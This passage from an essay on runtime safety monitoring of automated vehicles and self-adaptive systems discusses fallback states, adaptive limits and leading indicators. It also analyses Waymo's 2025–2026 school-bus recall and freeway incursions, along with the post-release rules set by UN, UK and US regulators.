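A fallback also has to be safe in the situation at hand. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback, and Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting for theirs. The number of possible situations grows quickly as sources of danger combine. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, combined ten, such as a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, and got 7,128 possible states. Counting only the ways a car could directly enter a dangerous state reduced this to 112, few enough for engineers to examine one by one.

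Monitors in different vehicles can also trigger each other. Halasz and Buhnova describe a hypothetical case in which a fast car accelerates to overtake a slower one. The slower car misclassifies the acceleration as a threat and speeds up to avoid a collision. The fast car also classifies this response as a threat and slows down. Both then return to their original speeds, and the cycle can begin again. Halasz and Buhnova propose replacing the single switch between normal and emergency control with graded responses based on how far each vehicle trusts the others. This might reduce the effect, but they present it as a vision and have not tested it.

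### Systems that change themselves

Limits are harder to set for a system that alters its own behaviour after release. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, define a safety-critical self-adaptive system by three conditions:

- It handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help.
- One part of it does the job, and another part monitors and reconfigures the first.
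- The part that does the job could contribute to an accident or fail to prevent one.

"Adaptation" here means a change in the machine, not in the people around it. Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe if neither the new configuration nor the switch to it can contribute to a hazard. Their example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The heater is dangerous if its outgoing water stays above 90°C for more than two seconds.

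| Type | What the heater may change | Why it should stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only things that cannot affect the safety function | An independent monitor cuts the power and closes a valve within two seconds |
| I | It chooses among ten settings | Engineers have shown that every setting is safe in all intended conditions |
| II | It chooses among ten settings, some of them safe only in certain conditions | It first confirms the conditions, for instance that the incoming water is fast-flowing and below 2°C |
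| III | It creates new neural networks to control the heating | It tests each network in simulation and watches for warning signs in use |

Engineers can finish the safety case before release for types 0 and I, but systems of types II and III have to update part of it themselves, by recording which conditions they now rely on or how their latest network performed.

Type II is riskier for a car than for a water heater because other drivers may respond to the car's new behaviour, whereas changing a heater's settings does not affect the temperature of the incoming water. Suppose a car observes that drivers in one city rarely cut in, and switches to a gentle setting that keeps long gaps. The long gaps then encourage drivers to cut in, so the switch can remove the condition that made the new setting safe.

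Sometimes the limits themselves have to change. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues argue in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control* that a limit which is right in normal operation can be dangerous in an emergency. A jet engine can lose thrust or destroy itself if the airflow through it becomes unstable, an event called a surge. In their example, the controller normally keeps a 6.6% margin from the point of surge. The normal limits protect the engine, but the aircraft could be lost if they prevented it from getting the maximum thrust it needed to avoid a collision. In that emergency, the controller reduces the margin to 1% and allows the turbine blades to run much hotter.

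Kurd and colleagues' conceptual framework continuously estimates present and future risk, finds a configuration that reduces the most serious danger, and checks that the change does not introduce a new one. Switching limits in flight could cause a sudden jump in the engine's controls. The framework also covers only conditions that engineers can imagine in advance, such as overheated blades, which Kurd and colleagues call "unexpected", because regular maintenance should prevent them, but not "unknown". Once a system has a relaxed limit for emergencies, pressure to perform may lead people to define more and more situations as emergencies, so the engineers also need to specify when the relaxed limit ends.

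### Adjusting the automation to the driver

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a car that continually adjusts its level of automation. It would estimate how fit and willing the driver is to drive, how demanding the surroundings are, and how much of the driving its features can do. It would then switch features on or off to keep the risk low.

For surroundings of constant difficulty, their formula is equivalent to:

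shortfall = 1 − D − V

D is the share of the necessary resources that the driver has available, and V is the share that the vehicle has. A negative shortfall means there is capacity to spare. If the shortfall is positive, the driver and the vehicle together cannot do the whole task, and the vehicle should act, for example by stopping safely.

Halin and colleagues warn that more automation may reduce the driver's involvement. Their formula leaves out this response, but the imaginary trip below includes it.

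| Stage of the trip | Driver (D) | Vehicle (V) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Motorway, where more features work | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| The driver relaxes | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Ordinary road again | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

On the motorway, the driver uses up the whole benefit of the extra automation, so Evans's f is −1. The trip becomes dangerous only when the car leaves the motorway before the driver has recovered. A car that continually measures D could detect this in time to begin restoring the driver's attention before the exit.

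Drivers would probably adapt to the adjustments as well. If looking tired or distracted brings more help, drivers learn that they can drive tired or distracted. Support and risk-taking would then increase together, as Melman and colleagues feared. Drivers might also learn to satisfy the measurement of D, as Tesla drivers did with the steering-wheel sensor. DEV is a theoretical proposal, and Halin and colleagues say that reliable ways to estimate all three quantities still need to be developed. A trial would need to last for months and include surprise tests of whether drivers can take over.

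### Indicators tied to assumptions

Crashes are a late sign that an assumption has failed. A leading indicator is a measurement that shows safety margins shrinking before an accident. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

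Diemert and Weber give their water heater an indicator of this kind, the time the outgoing water spends within 5% of the 90°C limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller because the margin has become too thin, even if the water was never dangerously hot.

Indicators of adaptation and organisational drift can take the same form. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, because a company would have to derive its own from its safety case.

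| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers keep watching the road | Glances away of more than two seconds per hour of partial automation, in each user's sixth month compared with the first | 25% increase | Stage harmless steering errors, and restrict the feature if users correct too few of them in time |
| No more than 5% of cut-ins leave under 10 metres | The share that do, by city and month | 7% | Reduce speed where this happens, recalculate the following limit and delay expansion |
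| The company completes its planned safety tests | The share of tests that staff skip or shorten before a release | 2% | Hold the release until someone outside the release team has reviewed each omission |

An indicator like the second can give a warning quickly because cut-ins are common. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 cut-ins a month in one city. If 5% are close, the company should expect 50 close cut-ins a month, and chance would produce more than 70 in fewer than 1% of months. If the true share rises to 8%, the count would exceed 70 in about 87% of months, so the company would probably detect the change within a month, while a rise in serious crashes could take years to detect.

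People can adapt to indicators too. Staff may reclassify a skipped test as unnecessary, for example. A count of glances also misses drivers whose minds wander, so the first response includes staged errors. A company that has crossed a threshold without an accident will be tempted to raise it, which is another form of migration. It should therefore decide in advance how it will respond to a crossing, and record every change to a threshold and the reason for it.

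### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A new software release then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release, so the behaviour emerged from its interaction with the new predictions.

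| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | New software release, on most cars by mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the event later identified as the first case |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause. NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
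| 2 December | Waymo decides on a formal recall |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars with seven school buses in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered about 16 million miles in that period. Waymo found the cause fairly quickly but had more trouble establishing whether the fix worked.

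The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations by 20 November. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the district complains that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and the cars involved may not yet have been updated. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January, so at least five violations happened after every car had the new software.

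The test in early December lasted four hours, and the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed it. If the cars had met a stopped bus 100 times during the test and behaved correctly each time, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%, by the 3/n rule. A car that failed once in 200 encounters would pass such a test 61% of the time. A test with staged buses in a car park also lacks the traffic that might confuse the software.

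The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the original defect. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The recall had corrected how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, but it could not prevent a remote worker's error. Part of the risk may have migrated from the software to the human check. A driver behind the Waymo car then passed the bus as well, perhaps taking the car's departure to mean the way was clear.

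FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that Waymo maintained its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This is possible, since four human drivers had passed the same bus on 12 January before the Waymo car did. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Allowing for holidays, the five later Waymo violations amount to roughly one per school week, or 36 in a school year, about 0.5% of the total. The claim would therefore hold in Austin only if Waymo's cars made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that meets the buses, which a company could check with its own mileage data.

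As a simpler safeguard, the school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the problem was solved. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo declined the district's request, saying that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The restriction would have worked whatever the cause of the violations, even if nobody had found it yet. A smaller restriction, such as keeping cars off school bus routes at those hours, might have cost the company less.

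*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. Later changes may have solved the problem, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation does not always lead to a citation.

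### Waymo on the freeways

Another of Waymo's fixes failed in 2026. In May, after its cars had driven into construction zones, the company stopped freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. According to SFist (2026), Waymo said that the software needed improvement. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, and that Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

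On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after the incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California.

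Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. But three cars running the same software entered the same closure, which suggests a common weakness. Because the cars share software, three that correctly avoid one closure also provide little more evidence than a single car would. The DMV acted before a collision occurred, in effect using incursions as a leading indicator. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes does not resolve the concern about incursions, because road workers could be in serious danger on freeways even while the overall injury rate stays low.

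The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has published a figure for how reliable the system must be. If the old software entered one in every 500 closures it met, for example, the new software would have to meet about 1,500 different closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that it was better. Waymo can collect this evidence in its ongoing freeway tests, which have specialists behind the wheel ready to intervene.

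### What regulators require after release

Laws on automated vehicles increasingly cover what happens after release, but they differ on who must do the monitoring and whether updates need approval.

| Rules | Monitoring in service | Software updates |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 157 (automated lane keeping) and 156 (software updates) | The manufacturer monitors safety-relevant incidents and reports critical ones to the approval authority | The manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates, and a new or extended approval if an update affects what the authority approved |
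| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government monitors the general performance of authorised vehicles and publishes a yearly report | The company responsible for the vehicle must ensure that it continues to meet the legal test for self-driving |
| US recall law | The manufacturer tells NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists | No approval in advance, but NHTSA can investigate whether a remedy worked |

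The UN rules apply in countries that have adopted them, and the United States has not. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving add requirements for a safety case and more extensive reporting from vehicles in service. Much of the British scheme depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027.

None of the rules in the table expressly requires anyone to track how users or other drivers adapt. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available at a given moment to take over, but not to record how the driver's attention changes over months. The British Act comes closest, because its safety principles must aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without automated vehicles, as well as to make those vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A government that took the first aim seriously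 would have to count crashes among other drivers who had changed their habits, even if no automated vehicle was involved.

American recall law can address adaptation only after it has become a safety defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, and it has now done the same for Waymo's school-bus fix. In both cases the agency had to judge a software update by what happened on the road afterwards.

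California has also given local officials a way to limit behaviour during operation. Sierra Daily News reports that the state's updated regulations let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter and that any already inside must leave. The rules also set new standards for remote staff and require more data from companies. An exclusion zone does not depend on the software recognising an emergency, but cars already inside still have to be able to leave. In a power cut like San Francisco's, a car waiting for a remote worker's answer might stay where it was.

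Regulators could require companies to report a few indicators of adaptation without first defining what counts as a defect. For instance, they could ask for monthly cut-in gaps by city, how closely other drivers follow the cars, and the results of surprise takeover tests among experienced users. Companies' sensors already record much of this. Comparable figures from several companies would also help show whether drivers were adapting to automated vehicles in general or to one company's software.
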